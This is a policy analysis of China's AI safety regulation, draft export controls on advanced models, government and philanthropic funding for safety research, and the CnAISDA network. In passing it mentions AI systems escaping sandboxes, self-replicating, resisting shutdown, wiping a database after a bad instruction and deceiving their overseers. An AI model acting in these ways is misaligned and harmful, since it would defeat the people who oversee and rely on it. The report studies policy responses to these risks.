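The newer texts cover more than content, but only some of them create duties for companies.

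| Text | Date | Legal force | Demand on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted October 28, 2025 | Law | None that is new |
| AI ethics review measures | April 2, 2026 | Departmental rule | Set up an ethics committee that reviews projects before they proceed |
| AI companion measures | Issued April 10, in force July 15, 2026 | Departmental rule | Respond to users in crisis; offer minors no virtual partners or relatives |
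| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document | No specific duty with a penalty |
| Agent safety standard | Still a draft | Mandatory once issued | Not yet final |
| Additions to the export-control catalogue | Proposed October 16, 2026 | Registration binds now; bans and licenses are proposals | Register exports of the listed technologies |

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these rules but requires the least of developers. Among other things, it commits the state to supplying data and computing power and to improving ethics guidelines. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. The article doesn't address the use of AI in cyberattacks, although that would be a natural subject for a cybersecurity law.

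The ethics review measures apply much earlier in a project than the filing rules. Universities, research institutes and companies must have a committee review an AI project before it proceeds, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. AI Safety in China found that an earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit" and that the final version dropped that exception.

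In principle, a committee could stop a dangerous experiment before anyone trained a model, but it is hard to predict how often this will happen. A company committee has to judge projects that its own employer wants to finish. The company can instead pay an outside service center to do the review, but that center may not then also carry out the expert review. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills. Those standards will largely determine whether a committee asks about loss of control or mostly about privacy and discrimination.

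Regulators dropped an expensive safety requirement from the final companion rule. The December 2025 draft covered all "human-like" AI and required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final rule covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and replaces the human takeover with a duty to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale.

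Protection for children became stricter at the same time. Companies now have to provide different modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not offer any minor a virtual partner or family member, which closes off part of the market. So the CAC is willing to make companies forgo revenue to prevent psychological harm, at least to children. The rule also encourages uses in childcare and care for the elderly.

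The May 2026 agent policy, which warns of "operational loss of control," comes closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. But the phrase also fits an agent that wipes a database because of a badly written instruction. As a policy document, it gives regulators a direction and leaves the duties to later texts.

The mandatory agent standard could impose those duties. If it required companies to prove that they can interrupt an agent, it would be China's clearest legal requirement for control over a model's behavior. But TC260's research on agents concentrates on data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, so the final standard may focus mainly on cybersecurity.

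### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and MOST proposed new limits on technology exports. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Under the proposal, companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a license to export restricted ones. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

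For large models, the restrictions cover core technology such as the weights (the trained parameters), source code and architecture. A model falls under them if it meets any one of three conditions, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
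- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size condition as applying to models trained on "important data," but both law firms treat training data as a separate ground for control.

The first condition sets the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by October 20. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. However, four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters.

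A model can pass one threshold and fall far short of the other because many Chinese laboratories use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model at a time. A common approximation for training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, which puts it over the size threshold of 2 trillion. Its name indicates that 95 billion of those parameters are active for each token (a word or part of a word). If Alibaba had trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, training would have taken 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10^25, operations, which is a fifth of the computation threshold. ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory could avoid the size threshold by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

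The third condition is the vaguest. It covers rankings for overall performance, specialized skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and *anquan*, but doesn't name the organizations whose rankings matter. Under a literal reading, a model could need an export license because it ranked among the ten safest in the world.

The cyber provisions are stricter. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the AI passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. According to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, the capabilities covered include high success rates at running malicious code, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replication. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a license if it met specified benchmarks. Such tools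 help defenders repair flaws but can also help attackers break in.

Self-replication and escape from sandboxes are also warning signs that alignment researchers look for, and neither is among the 31 risks in the chatbot test. But the draft controls only exports, so a Chinese company could build an agent with all of these abilities and run it in China without violating the catalogue.

The requirements also depend on how a company offers a model abroad. In answers published by Xinhua, a MOFCOM spokesperson said foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps or an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Installing a restricted model abroad would need a license, though the license could be automatic if the company used its own overseas cloud. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would also qualify for an automatic license. Technology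 already in the public domain would be exempt.

### Safety measure or protection of an industry?

MOFCOM presented the AI controls partly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson mentioned inherent and derivative risks, warned that "non-state actors" might use the technology to attack sensitive systems, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent had also used the term "non-state actors" when describing the aim of the US–China talks.

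Other accounts put more weight on keeping valuable technology in China. Regulators had been asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on overseas transfers since at least July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said one purpose of the controls was to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, called the listed technologies China's core assets and welcomed the draft as a counterweight to American chip controls.

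The catalogue's history fits this second explanation. In 2020 China added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. The new draft also covers a situation that arose when Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The interim rules already require registration when a change of ownership puts listed technology under foreign control.

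Much of the list has little to do with preventing accidents or misuse. It includes chip designs, methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI processors, and translation systems for China's minority languages. It also restricts highly accurate deepfake detectors. Selling those abroad would help other countries catch fraud, which is a global safety reason to export them, but a government might want to keep them secret to preserve an advantage or to stop forgers from studying them.

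The treatment of open-weight models is harder to explain on either account. The draft makes publishing a model's weights one of the easiest kinds of export to get approved, even though publication lets foreigners copy the technology and criminals remove its safeguards. A government determined to prevent either outcome would make approval hardest to get for publication. Colville's interpretation, that the priority is to monitor exports more than to obstruct them, fits this part best. He adds that the ministries have gained the power to delay or block a release later.

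That power could become important for safety, since the voluntary frameworks don't adequately address the misuse of open-weight models. For now, MOFCOM's registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Those details would help officials trace who has the technology, but they would also need test results to decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish.

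The safety motive is most convincing for the ban on malicious code. The biomedical section has a similar ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous. In both cases the government is worried about what people might do with a technology. The draft contains much less about AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Separating security from commercial advantage may also be artificial here. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

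The comment period ended on November 15, and there is no sign that the ministries had issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on December 3, still describes the additions as a proposal. Registration has been compulsory since October 16, even for exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed registration while the additions were still a draft.

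The new duty doesn't seem to have stopped major releases. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently, four days after the announcement. On October 22, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account had an interest in showing the system works smoothly, and prominent companies may get faster service than small ones.

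### The general AI law that hasn't appeared

A general AI law could impose duties on laboratories whether or not they offer anything to the public. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law to send to the legislature. In 2025 the council replaced the draft law with a looser reference to legislation on the healthy development of AI. The legislature still includes the subject in its own plans.

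Scholars have written three versions of their own. The first came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 and the second from the China University of Political Science and Law in 2024. Each is about 30 pages long. Nanjing University's law school published the third on April 9, 2026. It is 13 pages long because its authors want a short "basic law" that leaves the details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed three laws to accompany it, on risk, innovation and the government's use of AI.

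The Nanjing draft would ban AI uses that harm national security, assist terrorism, manipulate minors or carry out unlawful mass surveillance. A separate tier for high-risk activities includes AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure, as well as systems whose capacity for "social mobilization" or automated decision-making could cause systemic risk. Several articles of the draft limit how the state may use AI. AI Safety in China's summary of the draft doesn't list loss of control among the banned uses or the high-risk activities.

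Even this short version has met resistance. The same month, one article in state media said "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law, and another called a systematic law "not advisable." They argued that a statute would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. The authorities have instead added AI provisions to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

The lack of an AI law is fairly weak evidence about how much the state cares about safety, because the CAC can regulate without one, as it did with its generative AI rules. It could use the same powers to make developers test their most capable models before public launch for hacking ability, help with biological weapons or resistance to shutdown. No national rule is known to require this yet.

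## What the state spends on AI safety research

No official total for the Chinese government's spending on AI safety research is publicly known, and outsiders can't calculate one from what the agencies publish. Research grants should be a better indication than AI rules of what the party-state will give up for the sake of safety, because grants come out of public budgets, while companies pay most of the cost of complying with the rules.

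State spending on AI safety is hard to total, partly because the term *anquan* is broad. A figure that included political filtering and network defense would be much larger than one for alignment research alone. The money also flows through at least six channels, and very little is public about some of them.

Even China's total government spending on AI research of all kinds cannot be determined. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found $138 million in non-defense spending for 2018 that they could at least partly compare with US federal spending. Of this, $32 million came from the NSFC, $24 million from the science ministry's key research programs and $82 million from megaprojects, which are large national projects with strategic goals. They considered the sum a lower bound. CSET's figures for the same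 three channels totaled between $211 million and $452 million, partly because CSET was more willing to count a project as AI research based on the project's own description.

Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the government's broader spending on AI research. The NSFC and the key research programs were the only channels with enough public data to analyze in full, and they accounted for about a tenth of the $60 billion that central and local governments spent on non-defense research that year. Safety is a small part of AI research and has no agreed boundary, so an estimate of spending on it would be even less reliable.

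### What each channel discloses

| Channel | What officials publish | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC grants | Topics, planned number of projects, size of grants | How the money divides among topics; how much safety work the ordinary grants support |
| Key research programs | Tasks and, in some guides, a total | How much each task receives |
| Megaprojects | Tasks, performance targets and required outside funding; totals in the guides for 2020 to 2022 | The sums in the 2026 call |
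| Government investment funds | The announced size of a fund | How much the fund spends, when and on what |
| Local subsidies | Policies that name research topics | The amounts for safety |
| Core budgets of state laboratories | The laboratories' general missions | The share that goes to safety |

Investment funds announce by far the largest sums, but these are the least informative. Colvin and colleagues give the example of a $15 billion AI fund in Tianjin, which observers had compared with annual US research spending. The figure did not appear to be annual, limited to research, or even money already paid out.

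By early 2024, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu had all issued measures to promote AGI or large models, and some of these called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). The article gives no spending figures, and a call for research does not show that the research was funded.

The state laboratories may spend more on safety than all the special grant programs combined, or much less. According to an October 2026 article in ChinaTalk, none of the large state-backed bodies that work on AI safety has safety as its main job. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI also build models, and CAICT has many other duties. Estimating their safety spending would therefore require knowing both their total budgets and how each divides its staff and computing power between safety and other work. That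 division is hard to determine even in principle when the same team trains and tests a model.

### Two NSFC calls on generative AI

As of January 2024, China had made no major state investment in AI safety research, according to Concordia AI. Sixth Tone, which reported this view, described a new grant program from December 2023 for "generative AI safety and evaluation" as a possible turning point.

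The program seems to be the NSFC's call for basic research on generative AI, which took applications that January. It was less about safety than the description suggests. The NSFC planned to fund only six projects for one year at 500,000 yuan each, or 3 million yuan in all (about $430,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate used below).

One of the call's six topics was the alignment of large models with values and safety, and another was the automatic evaluation of what models generate, including whether it is accurate, useful and harmless. The other four were new architectures, cheaper training, models for particular industries, and how models acquire new abilities. If the NSFC funded one project per topic, the alignment project received about $70,000, which might support a few graduate students for a year.

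The alignment topic was a real research problem. The NSFC asked for methods that would generalize well and withstand attack, and it referred to "human" values without mentioning core socialist values. A researcher could have used the grant for work similar to that of Western alignment labs, or to improve the filtering of political content.

The NSFC's call on data science and frontier AI, a year later, was more than ten times as large. The NSFC planned to spend 35 million yuan ($5 million) on 10 to 15 projects, running from January 2025 to December 2026. It divided the call into 12 topics and put three of them under the heading "AI governance and safety":

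- **Evaluating interaction between people and AI agents.** Researchers would measure the security and privacy risks of single agents and of groups of agents working together.
- **Making models inherently safe and controllable.** This covers why models are vulnerable, how to protect their copyright with watermarks, and how to detect and correct abnormal behavior.
- **Recognizing AI-generated content and aligning models with values and ethics.** This includes alignment and red-teaming, but also fairness and the detection of AI-made text and images.

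So a quarter of the topics in a mainstream AI call were about safety, a clear change from what Concordia AI had described. But the NSFC grouped alignment and control with other subjects in the same topics, so it is hard to tell how much money went to alignment and control.

### How much of the money is for safety?

The call on data science and frontier AI gives enough information for a rough estimate. The NSFC did not say how it would divide the money, so the simplest assumption is an equal split:

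35 million yuan ÷ 12 topics ≈ 2.9 million yuan per topic

A narrow definition of AI safety research includes only work on alignment and controllability. Each of the last two safety topics has roughly three strands, one of which fits this definition. In the first topic, that strand is detecting and correcting abnormal behavior, and in the second, it is alignment with red-teaming. If the strands receive equal funding, these two account for a third of the two topics' money, or about 1.9 million yuan.

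A broader definition includes all three topics under the safety heading. One could also add a topic on the structure of complex training data, which the NSFC wanted studied partly because poor analysis of such data makes models harder to explain. The broadest reasonable definition adds three more topics on hallucinations or on models that perform unreliably on new data.

The final column of the table compares the grants with the NSFC's whole science fund budget for 2026, which is 41.86 billion yuan according to CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026). The column uses half of each amount because the grants last two years.

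| What counts as safety | Amount over two years | Share of the call | Yearly amount as a share of the NSFC's science fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control strands only | 1.9 million yuan | 6% | 0.002% |
| All three topics under "governance and safety" | 8.8 million yuan | 25% | 0.010% |
| Those three plus explainability | 11.7 million yuan | 33% | 0.014% |
| Those four plus reliability and hallucinations | 20.4 million yuan | 58% | 0.024% |

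The estimate of safety spending varies about tenfold depending on how safety is defined. Including explainability alone raises the figure for the safety heading by a third. Under every definition, the total is far below 0.1% of the NSFC's budget, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the entire call, most of it about making AI more capable, comes to only 0.04%.

The equal split is also an assumption. With 10 to 15 projects for 12 topics, the NSFC could have funded two on alignment or none, depending on the quality of the applications.

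A bigger problem is that special calls are a small part of what the NSFC does. It was due to fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). Scientists propose the subjects of many of these themselves, so an alignment project could receive money even if no call mentioned alignment. If one project in a thousand were about alignment and received average funding, those projects would receive roughly 42 million yuan in total, more than the whole call on data science and frontier AI. The estimate in the table therefore covers only the safety research that the NSFC specifically asked for, which may not be all the safety research it funds.

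### Does explainability count?

The NSFC also has a major research program on "explainable and generalizable" AI. Based on the title alone, there is a reasonable argument for counting all of it as safety research. If overseers could see how a model reaches its answers, they would have a better chance of noticing that it was deceiving them.

NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), which CSET translated, lists 17 topics and three grant sizes. The NSFC planned about 15 small exploratory projects at 400,000 yuan each, six medium ones at 3 million each, and three large ones at 8 to 12 million each. These total 48 to 60 million yuan ($7 million to $9 million), more than the funding for the call that included the three safety topics.

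None of the 17 topics is mainly about alignment, human control or dangerous capabilities. Two of the five exploratory topics concern the theory of how neural networks and large models work, including why training sometimes suddenly goes wrong and how models reason in several steps. This work could help alignment researchers understand what happens inside a model, but it could equally help a company train a better model at lower cost. If the exploratory topics were funded equally, these two would receive 2.4 million yuan.

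Four more of the medium-sized topics mention reliability or explainability as a goal. One combines logic with deep learning to make AI reasoning more rigorous. The others concern artificial neurons modeled on the brain, networks of chemical reactions, and the diagnosis of rare diseases. A method that shows doctors why a model suggests a rare disease may not help reveal whether a general-purpose agent is hiding something.

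These four topics would add about 8 million yuan. The guide therefore contributes zero, 2.4 million, 10.4 million or up to 60 million yuan to safety research, depending on how broadly one defines such research. The highest figure seems indefensible because it includes the design of new metal alloys.

The NSFC's 2026 guide to the same program has even less to do with alignment. The planned grants total 22 to 30 million yuan, about half the 2025 amount, for 11 topics that include fusion reactors, aircraft engines and the analysis of tissue samples. The topic closest to safety is a large project on "world models," which simulate how a physical environment will respond to an action. The NSFC wants researchers to use them to assess uncertainty, plan within limits on risk and support "safe decision-making." The examples are robots handling objects and navigating, so the project is mostly about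 helping robots avoid collisions. One other topic studies how neural networks change during training, again with the aim of training them better and designing new ones.

Rebecca Arcesati read an NSFC call from early 2026 as a sign that Beijing wants AI to transform scientific discovery. According to University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), she considers the individual grants modest but part of a systematic effort. The two guides to the explainable AI program fit this reading well, because explainability matters in them largely as a way to let scientists see where a prediction about a new material came from, without which they won't trust it.

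Programs that don't mention AI safety can also fund useful work. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for applicants, lists a program on intelligent software that includes a topic on formal verification. This means proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified, and the topic covers software that combines neural networks with logical rules. Some alignment researchers hope to use such proofs to guarantee limits on what an AI system can do. The program planned about 12 grants of 2.8 million yuan for the 13 topics funded at that level, so the verification topic might get one grant or none.

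Across the two generative AI calls and the two explainable AI guides, the NSFC planned to spend from about 2.4 million yuan ($350,000) to as much as 110 million yuan ($16 million) on safety, depending on the definition. The low figure covers only alignment and control. The high figure includes everything that touches on explainability or reliability, and the whole explainable AI program. People who quote a single figure for Chinese safety funding have chosen one of these definitions or something in between, probably without saying so.

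### The science ministry's money

The science ministry, MOST, has overseen larger sums. MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020), the applicants' guide to that year's AI megaproject, budgeted 560 million yuan ($80 million) of central government money for 22 tasks. The 2021 guide budgeted 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, and the 2022 guide budgeted 472 million yuan for 16. The 2022 tasks included research on legislation for trustworthy AI, which would produce advice for lawmakers rather than methods for controlling models.

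The guide to the AI megaproject's first public call of 2026 doesn't give total funding. The call has six tasks and allows up to 43 projects, nearly all meant to speed up science. Up to 18 would build AI agents for fields such as drug discovery and high-energy physics, up to 20 would collect and prepare scientific data, and two would work on storage and software for supercomputers. The remaining three are listed under safe and trustworthy services for scientific discovery.

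All three would compete to solve the same problem. AI systems for scientists invent references, reverse cause and effect, and propose experiments that nobody could carry out. The winning teams must build tools that catch at least 90% of false citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15% in the main uses, without reducing the model's general capability. They must also automatically detect and repair at least ten new kinds of safety risk. The problems to address include poisoned external tools and errors that grow as several agents work together.

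The "alignment" in the task's title means alignment with scientific mechanisms, so that a model's reasoning obeys the known laws of nature. A model could meet that standard and still pursue a goal its users never intended. Some of the work would help with that problem, though. For example, tools that trace each claim to its evidence could help an overseer check an AI agent's reports of its actions.

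For every yuan a project receives from the central government, it needs at least four from other sources. Under the official notice of the call, this outside money should in principle be cash, and applicants can't take it from other central or local government projects. If the state gives 10 million yuan to a team working on hallucinations, the team must find at least another 40 million. A press release could then describe a 50 million yuan project, although the state paid only a fifth of it.

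A company that sells AI tools to laboratories might well provide the 40 million, because fewer hallucinations would help sell its product. It is hard to imagine anyone doing the same for research on whether future models might deceive their overseers. The matching rule therefore steers the megaproject toward safety problems that customers will already pay to have solved, which is close to what the product-reliability explanation predicts.

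China also has a megaproject for cybersecurity. An undated guide to its third batch of public projects lists ten topics, the first being how power and police networks could survive a high-intensity attack by another state. The guide mentions the safety of AI models only in passing. A topic on cloud computing includes a requirement to recognize and block large models' abnormal behavior with more than 90% accuracy, and two topics cover ways to keep data secret while a model processes it. The guide gives no funding amounts either. Its emphasis fits a fear of foreign cyber capability much better than a worry about losing control of AI.

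In 2023 MOST budgeted 375 million yuan ($54 million) for 25 tasks in a key research program on social governance, according to its *“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023). The program's overall purpose was to support "Safe China," a campaign for public order, and it covered technology for public security, courts, regulators and public services. The 375 million yuan was 125 times the budget of the NSFC's generative AI call from the end of the same year. The two are different kinds of program, and much of the larger one may have nothing to do with surveillance. Still, it shows that the ministry can find substantial money for a kind of safety that the leadership has long wanted.

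### Why private donors don't fill the gap

In the United States and Britain, private donors funded research on AI risk well before governments did. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety is now $250 million to $600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion by 2027, as shareholders in AI companies become rich enough to donate. Independent safety work in China, by contrast, has "basically no money."

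Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. ChinaTalk notes that one or two of them could finance a whole research field, and gives mainly legal and political reasons why they haven't.

The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but also required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want charities to set a political agenda. A foundation that paid researchers to argue that the country's leading AI companies were moving too fast would risk being seen as doing so.

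The Overseas NGO Law, from the same year, requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits once received 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad, but that in the years after the law the same share came from Chinese sources. Western donors interested in AI safety must therefore meet these requirements to fund a Chinese group. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would be unlikely to allow such funding on a large scale even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk.

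Charitable giving in China is also small and cautious. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and individuals 22%, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67% and companies 7%. This probably makes an unusual cause like AI safety harder to fund, since one rich person can act on a private conviction more easily than a company that needs good relations with officials. Scandals at major charities have also made people reluctant to donate.

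The laws are only part of the explanation. Scientific research received around 10% of Chinese donations in 2023, or about $2 billion. One percent of that would be $20 million, four times the NSFC's whole call on data science and frontier AI. Donors can evidently support science without upsetting anyone, and a grant to a university laboratory for interpretability work would look much like their other gifts. In ChinaTalk's figures, health and education receive far more than any other cause, which suggests that donors prefer causes the state has already approved. If so, a clear official signal that safety research is welcome might bring in private money without any change to the law.

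For now, researchers outside companies depend almost entirely on the state for funding. Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong working on interpretability, told Sixth Tone in 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his research time on safety, partly because he couldn't find enough funding. He said many of his colleagues relied on "self-motivation" or volunteered their time. ChinaTalk describes the same problem for graduates in Beijing who worry about AI risk but are still expected to get a real job eventually.

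Because of this dependence, the small size of the official funding calls is more serious than it would be elsewhere. In the United States, a gap in public funding may only mean that officials have left a subject to private donors. China has hardly any such donors, although AI companies pay for some safety work of their own.

### Comparing China with Britain

The British government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million ($20 million) for research on alignment, control and interpretability, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By early 2026 the fund had nearly doubled and a second round was on the way, according to Granted AI (2026), a website for grant applicants.

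The British project's original £15 million is worth about 140 million yuan. The project also funds interpretability, so the fairest comparison is with the safety heading plus explainability in the NSFC's call on data science and frontier AI, which together come to 11.7 million yuan. By that measure, the British project was about 12 times as large at its launch. The ratio is about 70 with the narrowest definition of the Chinese spending and 7 with the broadest.

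These ratios are easy to misuse. Colvin and colleagues set four conditions for comparing Chinese and American spending on AI research: the money must come from the central government, it must be for AI, it must be for research, and the government must be likely to pay it. The same conditions can be applied to spending on safety research, but neither side of this comparison meets all four.

Some of the Alignment Project's money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to its expansion, and the original backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The project also offers computing power and venture capital, which aren't research grants. The NSFC's money comes from the central government, but only part of each safety topic is about alignment or control, and the figures are planned amounts that cover only direct costs. Chinese salaries are also generally lower, so the same sum probably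 pays for more work in China.

The choice of programs also biases the result. The Alignment Project is a flagship that Britain wanted to publicize internationally, while the NSFC call is the Chinese program with the most usable numbers. A fair comparison would include the core budgets of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, which could narrow the gap a great deal.

Even so, some of the differences are too large for accounting to explain. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has a £59 million ($79 million) program called Safeguarded AI. That is about as much as MOST budgeted for all 22 tasks of the AI megaproject in 2020, although China's AI industry is much larger than Britain's. None of the published Chinese calls commits nearly as much specifically to safety research.

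Both countries spend little compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Before the Alignment Project, even the largest private donor, Open Philanthropy, had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in a year, by Transformer's count. This is far below ChinaTalk's estimate for Western philanthropy, presumably because most safety donations go to policy work, training and other activities. Foreign spending totals also depend on how safety spending is defined.

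### Calls for a minimum share

Several prominent people in Chinese AI have argued that safety should have a guaranteed share of resources. In November 2023 Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just started an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested that 10% of capital go to safety. The same month Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a leading Chinese expert on AI governance, joined foreign scientists in calling for a third of AI research and development funding to be spent on it.

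The proposals use different measures. A company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still give them very few chips, and a tenth of capital would matter much more to a laboratory building data centers than to a university department. Only the call for a third of research funding applies directly to an agency like the NSFC.

Colvin and colleagues found that about 1% of the NSFC's spending in 2018 went to projects focused on AI. At the same share, the AI part of the 2026 science fund would be about 420 million yuan. A target of one third for safety would then be 140 million yuan a year, and Zhang's 10% would be 42 million. The three safety topics in the call on data science and frontier AI come to about 4.4 million a year. AI's share has almost certainly grown since 2018, which would raise the targets. Ordinary grants for safety research would close some of the gap, but nobody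 outside the NSFC knows how much.

The government is not known to have responded directly to these proposals, beyond the general call for more safety research in the 2025 World AI Conference's action plan. Neither the four NSFC guides nor the 2026 megaproject guide reserves a minimum share for safety. The call on data science and frontier AI came closest, with a quarter of its topics on safety, more than Lee or Zhang had asked for. The explainable AI program had no safety topics in the following two years, and only 3 of the megaproject's 43 possible projects were about making AI safe or trustworthy.

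A quota would also have to define what counts as safety research. If Beijing ordered the NSFC to spend a tenth of its AI money on *anquan* (safety or security), officials could meet much of the target by relabeling existing work on explainability, watermarks and hallucinations, and alignment researchers might not receive any new grants.

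## Safety institutes and published research

China's state laboratories don't publish how much they spend on safety, so the next best evidence is the work they produce. Several test AI models or study how to control them, and Chinese researchers publish far more on the subject than they did in 2023. But the organization that presents itself as China's AI safety institute does hardly any of this testing or research.

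### China's counterpart to the foreign institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, described it as the equivalent of the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

The British institute started with £50 million ($68 million) a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and studies how a developer could show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. It used Tsinghua University's address and phone number, and its website was only in English. Singer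 et al. concluded that it served mainly to represent China in international discussions and also advised the government.

CnAISDA's members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, stands out because it had little connection to AI. It is a body under the industry ministry, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among members who care more about safety. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

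Its founding document is ambitious for an organization with limited resources. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and encourages countries to invest more in safety technology. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, they did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

Fu also used the launch to defend Chinese industry's preference for open-source models. In an article in the *South China Morning Post*, she acknowledged that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. She was disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe.

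### Why the government settled for a network

Many observers had taken the Third Plenum's July 2024 call for AI oversight systems as a hint that China would create an institute to test frontier models. A senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* that creating the oversight systems required research on "frontier safety technology" and on the safety and controllability of general-purpose large models.

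Several groups then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. Zeng became one of CnAISDA's leaders.

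To set up a single agency, the government would have had to choose among these groups. With a network, it could include the main ones at almost no cost and put off deciding who should test Chinese models. It also avoided creating a new body that might have slowed Chinese companies down. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organizations, so the choice of a network doesn't by itself show that Beijing was indifferent to safety.

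The government had experts who could test models, but it gave their joint organization a diplomatic job, as one would expect if Beijing mainly wanted international standing. Singer and colleagues also think the government's support came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions, although they believe the experts themselves are sincerely worried about catastrophe. The experts may have justified an institute on grounds that officials would accept.

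CnAISDA's official status is still somewhat vague. Fu said only that it had government support. An official from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, later confirmed this in public, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

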